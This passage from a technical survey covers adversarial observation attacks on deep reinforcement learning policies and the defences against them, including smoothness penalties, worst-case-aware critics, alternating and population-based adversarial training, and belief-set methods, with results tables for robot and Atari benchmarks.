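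Regularisation can cause a critic attack to miss a weakness in the policy. If training has made the critic give good and bad actions almost the same value, its gradient contains little information about which observation would do harm, even if the policy still reacts strongly to small errors. Training a separate critic for the frozen policy helps, but the RS penalty can cause the same problem if λ is too large, because a critic whose output does not depend on the action incurs no penalty. An evaluator can check for this by also using MAD, which needs no critic, and a learned adversary, which needs no gradients from the policy.

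The search for the worst adversary has failed if the attack it finds does less damage than random noise, or if the policy does better when the adversary has a larger budget. Adding optimisation steps should also eventually stop increasing the damage. Zhang and colleagues increased an attack on their most robust Atari policies from 10 steps to 50 and found no further damage, which suggests that this search had converged. An attack with a different objective could still be stronger.

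A policy's robustness also depends on luck in training, so results from a single policy may reflect the random seed more than the method. For each method in their 2021 comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with the same settings and reported the one with median robustness.

Picking the lowest of many averages introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose a policy's return has a standard deviation of 800 across runs, and the evaluator tests 200 adversaries on 50 runs each. Each average has a standard error of about 113. Even if all the adversaries were equally strong, the lowest average would typically be about 310 points below the true return. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the selected adversary again on new episodes and reporting only the new average.

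## Training a policy whose actions change little under observation errors

Because an observation adversary works only through the policy's actions, one defence is to train a policy whose actions barely change when the observation does. The designer adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two action distributions, and κ is the penalty weight. Zhang and colleagues derived the penalty from their 2020 bound, which limits the loss under attack in terms of the largest such difference in any state. A program can't search every state, so they sum over the states the policy visits in training. The policy acts on true observations in training, and the program only calculates how it would have acted on false ones.

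### The penalty for three kinds of policy

A PPO policy for a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance Σ is the same in every state. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence, using $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the KL divergence depends only on the distance between the means. This gives the SA-PPO penalty:

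$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

Suppose a car's steering command has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a false reading moves its mean from 0.5 to 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.125, so the total variation distance is at most 0.25, and its actual value is 0.20. The MAD attack maximises the same expression that appears inside the maximum, so SA-PPO in effect trains the policy to resist MAD.

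Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an algorithm that learns a single action for each state. Two different actions then have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are, and the bound says nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues get around this by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If the actions are a small distance $d$ apart, the total variation distance is about $d/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. The SA-DDPG penalty is therefore proportional to

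$$\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert_2.$$

(The constant in the paper is twice as large because the proof omits the factor of one half in the definition of total variation. The choice of κ absorbs the difference.) Training doesn't require the noise, but the bound applies only to a policy that adds it when deployed.

A DQN estimates $Q(s,a)$ for a finite list of actions and takes the one with the highest value, $a^*$. An attack has no effect at a given step unless another action overtakes $a^*$. SA-DQN penalises this with a hinge loss:

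$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

With $c=0.1$, the loss pushes $a^*$ further ahead until it leads every other action by at least 0.1 under the worst permitted observation. After that the loss is constant, so training can concentrate on the reward. Because $a^*$ is the network's own choice of action, the penalty stabilises it whether or not it is a good one.

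### Finding the observation that changes the action most

Each penalty contains a maximum over false observations, which the program has to find again at every training step. For SA-PPO, plain gradient ascent from the true observation fails, as it does for MAD. If $\mu(s)=2s$ and the variance is 1, the quantity to maximise is $4(\hat s-s)^2$. Its gradient, $8(\hat s-s)$, is zero at the starting point $\hat s=s$, so the search never moves. SA-DQN doesn't have this problem because its margin usually has a nonzero gradient at the true observation.

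Langevin search adds random noise ξ to each step:

$$\hat s_{k+1}=\mathrm{proj}_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s_k+\eta\nabla F(\hat s_k)+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\xi\Big].$$

Here $F$ is the quantity to maximise, η is the step size and τ sets the amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues found ten steps sufficient for SA-PPO. The search gives a lower bound on the true maximum, so the policy may still react strongly to an observation that the search missed.

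Convex relaxation gives an upper bound instead. It replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler limits on the unit's output and carries these limits through the layers. The version that needs the least computation tracks only an interval for each unit. Suppose two hidden units both compute $1+e$, where $e$ is an error between −0.1 and 0.1, and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but the intervals only show that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the input and would give zero here. Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with a tighter method, which took a few times as long as running the network normally.

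*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reported a bug in the Langevin code released with SA-PPO. Early in training, when the budget is still small, the bug made the steps so small that the search was almost plain gradient ascent. The bug was carried into later codebases. The paper also found that one step of power iteration, which starts from a random direction, gave a better estimate than ten steps of correctly implemented Langevin search. Langevin search still fell far short of the relaxation's upper bound. Such a gap can mean that the search misses harmful observations, that the relaxation is loose, or both.

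### What the penalties achieved in 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies with five attacks: random noise, a critic attack, MAD, robust Sarsa (RS), and a combination of RS and MAD. Each entry below gives the natural reward, then the reward under the strongest attack.

| Training method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 → 733 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
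| Attacks on 50% of training steps | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
| Attacks on all training steps | 6 → 4 | −113 → −115 | 141 → 113 |
| SA-PPO, Langevin search | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

Naive adversarial training (the two rows with attacks during training) produced policies that could not do the task even without an attack. However, the training used the weak critic attack that minimises $V(\hat s)$, so the result is little evidence of how training with a better adversary would perform.

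SA-PPO raised the natural reward on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 state variables, and the advantage held across at least 15 training runs of each method. The Hopper result is weaker, since SA-PPO still lost 60% of its reward. The test also did not include learned adversaries, which were later much more damaging to SA-PPO on Ant.

SA-DDPG improved the worst result on all five robot tasks tested. With convex relaxation, it kept the full reward of 1,000 for balancing an inverted pendulum, whereas ordinary DDPG's reward fell to 92. On Ant, it earned 1,820 under the strongest attack, compared with 142 for ordinary DDPG.

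For Atari games, the attack used ten gradient steps with a budget of 1/255.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | Attacks on 50% of training frames | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

In RoadRunner, SA-DQN with relaxation earned a reward of about 44,700 with or without the attack, while the attack reduced the reward of a policy from naive adversarial training from 22,944 to 14. Relaxation somewhat lowered SA-DQN's reward without an attack in Freeway, and it lengthened training from about 15 hours to 50 on one graphics card.

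### Small changes in action can still be costly

The car from the first section shows a weakness in this approach. The penalty favours a small steering gain, because a GPS error then changes the steering less. But a smaller gain doesn't reduce how far a steady GPS error displaces the car, and it lets crosswinds push the car further off course.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that smoothness penalties ignore the consequences of an action. In their example, one of two routes home passes close to a bomb. Both routes earn the same reward without an attack, and a smoothness penalty can make the steering equally steady on both. But the route away from the bomb is safer, because even a tiny deviation near the bomb is fatal.

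Test results show the same problem. One policy in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) earned 3,649 without an attack and 3,607 under MAD, but only 650 under a learned adversary, which accounts for the consequences of each action. The paper proposes controlling the largest error in the value estimates during training, because the average error can be small even when the error is large in a state that the adversary can exploit.

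### Worst-case-aware training

Liang and colleagues' answer to their own objection is to estimate how much the policy would earn under attack, without training an adversary. Their method, WocaR-RL, first uses convex relaxation to find the set $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ of actions that false observations could cause in state $s$. It then trains a second critic to satisfy

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\beta\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big].$$

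Suppose an action earns 1 now and leads to a state where the policy's usual action is worth 10, but a false observation could make the policy take an action worth 4. At β = 0.9, the first action has an ordinary value of $1+0.9\times10=10$ and a worst-case value of $1+0.9\times4=4.6$. If the relaxation also includes an action worth 2 that no permitted observation can cause, the estimate falls to 2.8. Including extra actions can only lower the estimate, so the exact solution is a lower bound on the value under attack. A trained critic only approximates this solution, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

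The critic learns from transitions that ordinary training has already collected. The policy then learns to prefer actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value, which would lead it away from the bomb. The method also multiplies the smoothness penalty in each state by

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a\underline Q(s,a).$$

This weight is small where even the worst action does little harm, and large where a mistake would be expensive.

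Liang and colleagues report that on Walker2d, WocaR-RL achieved a worst-case reward 20% higher than that of the best previous method, which alternated between training the policy and training an adversary. WocaR-RL also used about half the training samples and half the time. The simulated walker trained with WocaR-RL learned to lower its body, while the one trained with the earlier method hopped on one leg, possibly because its policy had adapted too closely to one attacker.

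It is less clear which part of the method produced these gains. Andam and colleagues found that the published code left out the weights $w(s)$. The code also computed the set of possible actions for ε = 0.01 on every robot, although the usual test budgets are 0.05 to 0.15. Errors larger than 0.01 can cause actions outside that set, so the critic's estimate isn't a lower bound at the test budgets.

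### Treating robustness as a constraint

Two papers from September 2026 develop these ideas. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) derives bounds that combine the smoothness penalty with other methods, including RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021). RADIAL uses the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. It gives each better-than-average action the lowest probability that a false observation could cause, and each worse-than-average action the highest. It then trains the policy to do well with these probabilities.

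Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ be the policy's behaviour under its worst adversary. The new bound is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}}\big[A(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\beta\max|A|}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{wc}})\big],$$

where both averages are over states from runs without an attack. The first term measures how much value the changed actions lose. The second is a smoothness penalty, which allows for the different states that those actions lead to.

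In the earlier two-state example, where the policy matches its observation with probability 0.6 and β is 0.9, the attack causes a loss of 2. The first term is also exactly 2, because actions in this example don't affect later states. The second term adds 21.6, for a total of 23.6. The bound based on smoothness alone, with its constant corrected, is 40.

The bound for worst-case-aware training amounts to $g\le2b-g$, where $g$ is the true loss and $b$ is the smoothness bound. This is $g\le b$ rearranged, and it is never tighter because $2b-g$ is at least $b$. It therefore does little to explain why combining the two methods works.

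The paper's practical change is to adjust the penalty weight κ during training. The designer sets a tolerance η, and the policy maximises its return subject to

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{wc}})\le\eta\,|J(\pi)|.$$

The algorithm replaces the left side with one of the upper bounds. It raises κ when the bound exceeds the tolerance and lowers κ otherwise. Ordinary penalty training keeps κ fixed. The algorithm is called RaC-SA when it uses the smoothness bound and RaC-Radial when it uses the RADIAL bound.

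In practice, the tolerance η is a tuning parameter and doesn't limit the loss, because the algorithm drops some terms of the bounds and estimates the largest reward from recent runs. Under the worst attack, the Hopper policy lost 53% of its return with a tolerance of 20%, while the HalfCheetah policy lost only 4% with a tolerance of 50%.

### Estimating the attacked return from ordinary runs

The other September paper introduces Adversarial Importance Sampling (Advis), which needs neither a second critic nor attacked runs. It weights ordinary runs by how much an attack would change their likelihood. Suppose a policy takes a good action with probability 0.8, and false observations could lower this to 0.6. A run with two such actions gets a weight of $(0.6/0.8)^2\approx0.56$. A bad action whose probability could rise from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the weight of its run. The weighted average of the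 returns estimates the return under attack. It accounts for repeated attacks because each run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at all its steps.

Over long runs, these weights can become very large or very small. If the ratio is 0.99 at every step, a run of 1,000 steps has a weight of about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues therefore work with short windows of each run, raise ε gradually, and can also rescale the weights so that they sum to one. Short windows make training more stable but limit how far ahead the method can account for the effects of an attack.

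Advis computes its attacked probabilities with the RADIAL rule, which is based on each action's advantage without an attack. But as the valley and mountain roads example showed, the worst adversary may leave one action alone to do more damage later. The rule also treats each sampled action separately, so for a normal distribution the resulting values may not all come from one policy. The estimate is useful for training, but it isn't the true worst-case return.

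### Results against 2,328 attackers

Both papers trained PPO policies for two million steps and tested each against 2,328 learned attackers of three kinds: RS, end-to-end adversaries, and the director and actor. Each entry below gives the natural reward, then the lowest reward under any attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
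| SA-PPO | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL with smoothness penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL without smoothness penalty | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with smoothness penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
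| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

The worst-case critic did badly without a smoothness penalty. On Walker2d, the penalty alone also did badly, but a policy trained with both lost little. Liang and colleagues are therefore right that smoothness is not enough, but the results suggest a value estimate works best alongside a smoothness penalty rather than in place of one.

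The Advis paper reports that Advis has the best worst-case results on all three robots, but it compares Advis only with uncombined methods. Two combined methods do better, RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on Walker2d. Advis has the highest worst-case reward on Hopper, although its lead over SA-PPO under RS attacks shrinks at ε = 0.1, where Advis scores 1,116 and SA-PPO 1,079. The comparison also leaves out the method of Belaire and colleagues, which did not converge within two million steps.

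For each method, the researchers selected the policy that performed best under all the attacks, so the table shows what extensive tuning can achieve rather than the result of a typical training run. The lowest reward can also depend on a few attackers. On Walker2d, Advis did better on average than SA-PPO against the strongest 2% of attackers, but SA-PPO did better when the average included more attackers.

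Training on HalfCheetah took 2.2 hours for SA-PPO, 2.5 for RaC-SA and 3.0 for RaC-Radial. Advis took 0.9 hours with large batches and 1.7 hours with batches closer in size to those of the other methods.

### Signs of a badly chosen penalty weight

In the car example, a larger κ makes the steering less sensitive to GPS errors but lets the wind push the car further off centre. Suppose the crosswind is 1 metre per second, the GPS error can be half a metre, and the designer minimises the squared displacement caused by the wind plus κ times the squared change in steering caused by the error. At κ = 1, the best gain is 1.41 and the wind moves the car 0.71 metres. At κ = 100, the best gain is 0.45 and the car settles 2.24 metres off centre, which is outside its lane. At κ = 0.01, the wind moves the car only 0.22 metres, but a false reading can change the steering by 2.2 metres per second.

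If κ is too small, the natural reward stays high but the reward under attack is about as low as with ordinary training. SA-PPO's Walker2d result in the table fits this pattern. Andam and colleagues tried weights only up to 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues had tried values up to 1, so a larger weight might have helped.

If κ is too large, the policy reacts too little even to real changes in the state, and the natural reward falls. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes this as a loss of expressiveness from penalties that smooth the policy across the whole state space. Increasing κ further also lowers the reward under attack, because the policy no longer does the task properly. The adaptive methods can fail in the same way. When Andam and colleagues tightened RaC-Radial's tolerance on HalfCheetah from 20% to 10%, its reward under RS attacks fell from 4,680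 to 888.

A penalty weight that works well for one algorithm or task may work poorly for another. For most robots, Zhang and colleagues searched weights between 30 and 1,000 for SA-DDPG, but between 0.003 and 1 for SA-PPO. They also raised ε gradually during training so that the policy could learn the task before it had to resist the largest errors. A designer should compare several weights using both the natural reward and the reward under strong attacks. A low penalty during training doesn't establish that the policy is robust, because the penalty is also low when the search for the worst observation fails.

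When every penalty weight large enough to be useful reduces natural reward too much, a different penalty may help. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises changes in the action from one time step to the next. In most of its tests, this made policies about as insensitive to observation noise as several direct penalties did. The paper attributes the performance loss usually seen with direct penalties to restricting the action in many directions of the state space at once, including directions in which the system rarely moves. Penalising changes over time works only if similar states tend to lead to the same next states. Insensitivity to random noise also does not guarantee resistance to an adversary, who can alter observations in exactly the directions in which the system rarely moves.

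## Training against a learned adversary and giving the policy memory

Smoothness penalties make a neural network less sensitive to small errors, but a policy can be fragile even without a network. In the 2021 gridworld of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, the agent follows a table of actions that is optimal when its observations are accurate. An adversary can repeatedly drive this agent into traps by reporting neighbouring cells in place of the true one.

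The agent earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 whenever it hits a trap. The paper gives the total reward under attack as minus infinity because the run never ends, but with the discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return can't fall below −10. Every entry in the table is correct, but the adversary makes the agent look up the wrong one. Smoothing the table wouldn't help, because a policy that took the same action in every pair of neighbouring cells would take the same action everywhere.

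A policy with memory can avoid the traps if the adversary is frozen, because the agent then faces a POMDP and can use the history of reports and actions. Suppose the adversary reports cell A whether the agent is in A or in its neighbour B. The agent can't tell from the report alone which of the two cells it is in. But if it was in A and just tried to move to B, and such moves succeed 90% of the time, it is in B with probability 0.9.

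A POMDP solver found a policy with eight internal memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. Memory helps especially in this gridworld because the agent always starts in the same cell. If every move succeeded, the agent could count its moves and ignore the reports, so no observation adversary could affect it. When moves can fail or the starting cell varies, the agent needs the reports, and a policy computed for one adversary may do badly against another.

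*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) gives a way to measure this weakness. The user specifies how much return the policy may lose, and the method searches for the largest change in the observation probabilities that keeps the loss within that limit. The changed probabilities depend only on the state and action in one version, but can also depend on the history in the other. The largest allowable change can't be greater in the second version, because an adversary with access to the history can always ignore it.

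### Alternating between the policy and the adversary

Exact POMDP solvers can't handle simulated robots, so Zhang and colleagues train both sides as neural networks. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), works as follows:

1. Freeze the adversary and run the policy on the altered observations, recording those observations, the actions and the rewards.
2. Update the policy with PPO to raise the reward.
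3. Freeze the policy and run it again, recording the true states, the adversary's perturbations and the negative of each reward.
4. Update the adversary with PPO, then return to step 1.

Each side makes one update per round, so neither finishes learning before the other changes. The policy faces a POMDP when the adversary is frozen, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a recurrent policy, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. An LSTM keeps a list of numbers, here 64, and updates it with each new observation. Training traces the effect of earlier observations over up to 100 steps to adjust what the network stores.

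The policy's critic also receives the altered observations. Using the true states to train the policy and its critic, which is possible in a simulator, gave worse results.

The table gives the natural reward, then the lowest reward under six kinds of attack, for the policy with median robustness in each setting.

| Training method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
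| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 7,117 → −660 | 5,687 → −872 |
| PPO, recurrent | 3,060 → 784 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 5,609 → −886 | 5,696 → −513 |
| Training on critic attacks | 2,755 → 291 | 4,058 → 733 | 5,241 → 447 | 3,469 → −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 4,292 → 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 4,894 → 33 |
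| ATLA, recurrent | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 5,612 → 716 |
| ATLA, recurrent, with smoothness penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 6,157 → 4,806 | 5,359 → 3,765 |

Memory alone helped little, and on HalfCheetah the recurrent PPO policy did slightly worse under attack than the non-recurrent one. Training without attacks does not reward a policy for cross-checking its observations. With ATLA, memory raised the lowest reward on all four robots. ATLA without memory also did much better than training on critic attacks, so the choice of training adversary mattered too.

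ATLA without memory or a penalty was less robust than SA-PPO on every robot. Zhang and colleagues write that it was more robust on Hopper and Walker2d, but their own figures contradict this. On Ant, even recurrent ATLA lost most of its reward until they added the smoothness penalty. They explain that the penalty makes the network less sensitive, while the learned adversary exposes poor decisions like those in the gridworld. The results fit this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include a recurrent policy trained with the penalty and no adversary, so it doesn't show how much of the final improvement requires adversarial training.

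On Hopper, no penalty weight gave SA-PPO as high a reward under attack as ATLA did, and increasing the weight to 1 reduced SA-PPO's natural reward to 1,436.

ATLA takes more training than ordinary PPO. For the three smaller robots, Zhang and colleagues used 5 million steps instead of 2 million. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra runs for the adversary. For any fixed pair of policy and adversary, the adversary's expected return is the negative of the policy's, so one critic is enough for both. Their algorithm is also off-policy, so it can reuse transitions collected under earlier policies.

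### Why alternation can cycle

In the two-state example from the discussion of SA-MDPs, the policy earns 1 when its action matches the true state, and the adversary may report either state. Suppose the adversary starts by reporting the true state, and the two sides then take turns training, each until it finds its best reply to the other. The policy learns to match its action to the report, so the adversary learns to report the wrong state. The policy then learns to choose the action for the opposite state, and the adversary goes back to reporting the true one. Each policy earns 1 per step against the adversary it trained with and 0 against the next one. A policy that chose its action by coin flip would average 0.5 per step against any of these adversaries.

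Smaller updates don't remove the problem. If the policy trusts a report with probability $p$ and the adversary lies with probability $q$, the expected reward per step is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

Under small alternating gradient steps, $p$ and $q$ circle around 0.5 without settling there. If training stops at $p=0.7$, a new adversary can reduce the reward to 0.3. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting more randomly, dampens the circling. Zhang and colleagues sometimes used a larger entropy bonus for ATLA, though to encourage exploration.

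Schott and colleagues note that robust value iteration converges to the best worst-case policy for a finite set of states when the adversary alters the transitions and the agent sees the true state. Alternating training has no comparable guarantee when the adversary alters observations.

Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA reliably converged on all four robots, so cycling may not be a serious problem for them. But robustness did not improve steadily. When they tested the recurrent Hopper policy with the smoothness penalty at five equally spaced points in training, its rewards under RS attacks were 716, 631, 1,089, 3,181 and 2,244. On Walker2d they were 882, 1,744, 739, 2,550 and 3,239. The drops could come from cycling or from the ordinary instability of reinforcement learning. Since the last policy may not be the most robust, a designer should save policies throughout training and attack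 several of them.

### Specialising in one adversary

A policy can also learn to resist its training adversary without becoming robust to others. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compares ATLA with PA-ATLA, a version that trains against Sun and colleagues' director and actor instead of an end-to-end adversary. Both versions use memory and a smoothness penalty. Each entry gives the reward under a new end-to-end adversary, then under a new director and actor.

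| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLA | 1,772 / 1,232 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 3,765 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,529 / 2,521 | 3,450 / 2,248 | 4,872 / 3,840 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

On every robot, ATLA did slightly better than PA-ATLA against the end-to-end kind of adversary it had trained with, and PA-ATLA did much better than ATLA against the director and actor. ATLA collapsed on Ant partly because the director and actor are a stronger attack, which also defeats policies that never trained against an adversary. Hopper gives clearer evidence of specialisation, because PA-ATLA lost more to the end-to-end adversary there even though the director and actor are usually the stronger attack on that robot.

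### Training against a population

One remedy for both problems is to keep the old opponents. Liang and colleagues do this in GRAD, the training method in their 2023 paper on errors that can change only gradually. GRAD adapts policy space response oracles, an algorithm for large games. It keeps a population of policies and a population of adversaries, and estimates the average return for every pair. It then solves the table of averages as a small zero-sum game, which gives the probability with which each side should use each member of its population.

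The program then trains a new policy against adversaries drawn with those probabilities, and a new adversary against policies drawn in the same way. It adds both to the populations, fills in the missing table entries and solves the game again. Training can stop when neither the new policy nor the new adversary improves on the current solution.

In the two-state example, the populations soon contain a policy that treats the reports as true, a policy that reverses them, an adversary that reports the true state, and an adversary that reports the other state. The solution gives each policy a probability of one half, for an average reward of 0.5. The cycle ends because a policy that exploits the newest adversary must still play against the older one.

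Drawing a policy once per run can fail, however, because an adversary that sees the policy's first action can work out whether the policy trusts or reverses the reports, then choose reports that make every later action wrong. A policy that flips a coin at each step doesn't have this weakness. Further rounds of training could produce such an adversary and then a better policy.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium for tasks with finitely many steps and discrete actions, provided that each added policy is close to a best response. The proof relies on having finitely many deterministic policies to add, though ten observations and four actions already allow about a million memoryless ones. The proof doesn't cover the robots in the experiments because their actions are continuous.

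GRAD trained policies against errors that change gradually. On five simulated robots, its average reward under such attacks was 45% higher than that of the best competing method. A robot trained with WocaR-RL tended to fall to one side under these attacks, while the GRAD robot stayed more stable. GRAD also did well against adversaries whose errors did not have to change gradually.

GRAD received more training than the ATLA policies in this comparison. It trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA policies trained for 2 to 10 million. The test adversaries were also imperfect, since the attacks on WocaR-RL became weaker when Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit on how fast the error could change.

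### Choosing among policies during use

Liu and colleagues argue that training for the worst case is often too pessimistic. A real attacker may first have to break into a protected sensor, so it may be able to attack only occasionally or weakly. A policy built to survive the worst attack may therefore give up reward on every ordinary run to protect against an attack that rarely happens. The worst attack is also difficult to find.

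Their method, PROTECTED, trains several policies and chooses among them during use. It aims for low regret, which is the difference between the total return of the best single policy in hindsight and the return actually earned. At the start of each run, the program draws one policy at random, and afterwards it updates the probabilities by

$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i\le t}\hat R_i(\pi)\Big).$$

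Here η controls the speed of adaptation. $\hat R_i(\pi)$ is the return in run $i$ divided by the probability of having drawn π, or zero if the program drew another policy. The division compensates for the fact that some policies get fewer trials. With $K$ policies, $T$ runs of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a suitable η keeps the expected regret per run, relative to the best policy in the set, at or below

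$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 runs of 1,000 steps, this is about 200 out of a possible return of 1,000.

The set of policies must include a good response to each likely attack. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every adversary, so adding it to the set doesn't help. To find a policy that isn't dominated, the program trains a new policy and an adversary together, maximising the new policy's lead over the best existing policy against that adversary. This trains the adversary to find an attack that the new policy can handle and the existing ones can't, which may not be the most damaging attack.

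With five policies, the method did better than WocaR-RL on all four robots, without an attack and under the most damaging test attack. On Walker2d, it earned 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the most damaging one, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR-RL. The gain under attack was smaller on HalfCheetah, where the method's lowest reward was 4,411 and WocaR-RL's was 4,269. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods. Training took about twice as long as it did for PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL.

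The program needs time to adapt before it earns these rewards. Against a new but unchanging attacker, it found the best policy within 800 runs, but an attacker who wants to crash a car once could do so before then. The theory also assumes that the adversary doesn't react to the victim's actions during a run, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker that identifies the current policy and adjusts its attack.

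The choice between worst-case and adaptive training therefore depends on whether the system can tolerate early losses. If some mixture of the policies guarantees a certain return against every permitted adversary, a low-regret method achieves nearly that return on average over enough runs, and it can achieve more if the attacks are weak. But low average regret still allows failures in early runs, so a designer who can't accept a failure on the first attacked run needs a single policy that is robust from the start.

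Some problems also need a very large set of policies. If the two-state task lasts $H$ steps, an adversary can follow any of $2^H$ patterns of true and false observations, and each pattern has a different best reply. Liu and colleagues prove that any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls at least 1/4 short of the best return against some adversary. For ten steps, avoiding that shortfall would take 1,024 policies. The robot results suggest that useful sets can be much smaller, but they don't show that five policies are close to optimal.

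Population methods also still require a lot of computation for images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes both alternating and game-theoretic training as too computationally demanding to scale to them. Kaplowitz and colleagues' exact solver for policies with memory handles only short problems. For larger ones, they suggest neural networks trained by self-play, which would lose the solver's error bounds.

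### Acting for the worst state that fits the history

A recurrent network has to discover for itself what to remember. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* instead tells the policy to remember the set $M_t$ of true states that are consistent with the history. At first, $M_0$ contains every state within ε of the first report. After each action, the program finds all the states that the system could have reached from $M_t$, then keeps those within ε of the new report:

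$$M_{t+1}=\{s':p(s'|s,a_t)>0\text{ for some }s\in M_t\}\cap B_\varepsilon(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose a car is between 0.7 and 0.9 metres from the middle of its lane. It steers back by 0.4 metres, and the wind can move it by up to 0.1 metres either way, so it is now between 0.2 and 0.6 metres from the middle. A GPS with an error of up to half a metre reads 0.9, which on its own allows any position from 0.4 to 1.4. Only positions from 0.4 to 0.6 metres are consistent with both the motion and the reading.

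The policy then takes the action with the best worst-case value over the set:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_t}Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q$ estimates the return when the policy keeps acting on altered observations. SA-DQN's penalty instead covers the whole neighbourhood of each true state, including states inconsistent with the history.

This set contains the same information as the information state of H-infinity control for an adversary with a cap and no penalty, provided that there is no running cost. With a running cost, the information state also includes past costs, which can change the choice of action. Suppose the car could be at A, where the run would have cost nothing so far, or at B, where it would have cost 10. The first action would add 5 at A and nothing at B, and the second would add nothing at A and 5 at B. Both actions have a worst future cost of 5, but the worst total is 10 for the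 first and 15 for the second, so only the information state gives a reason to prefer the first.

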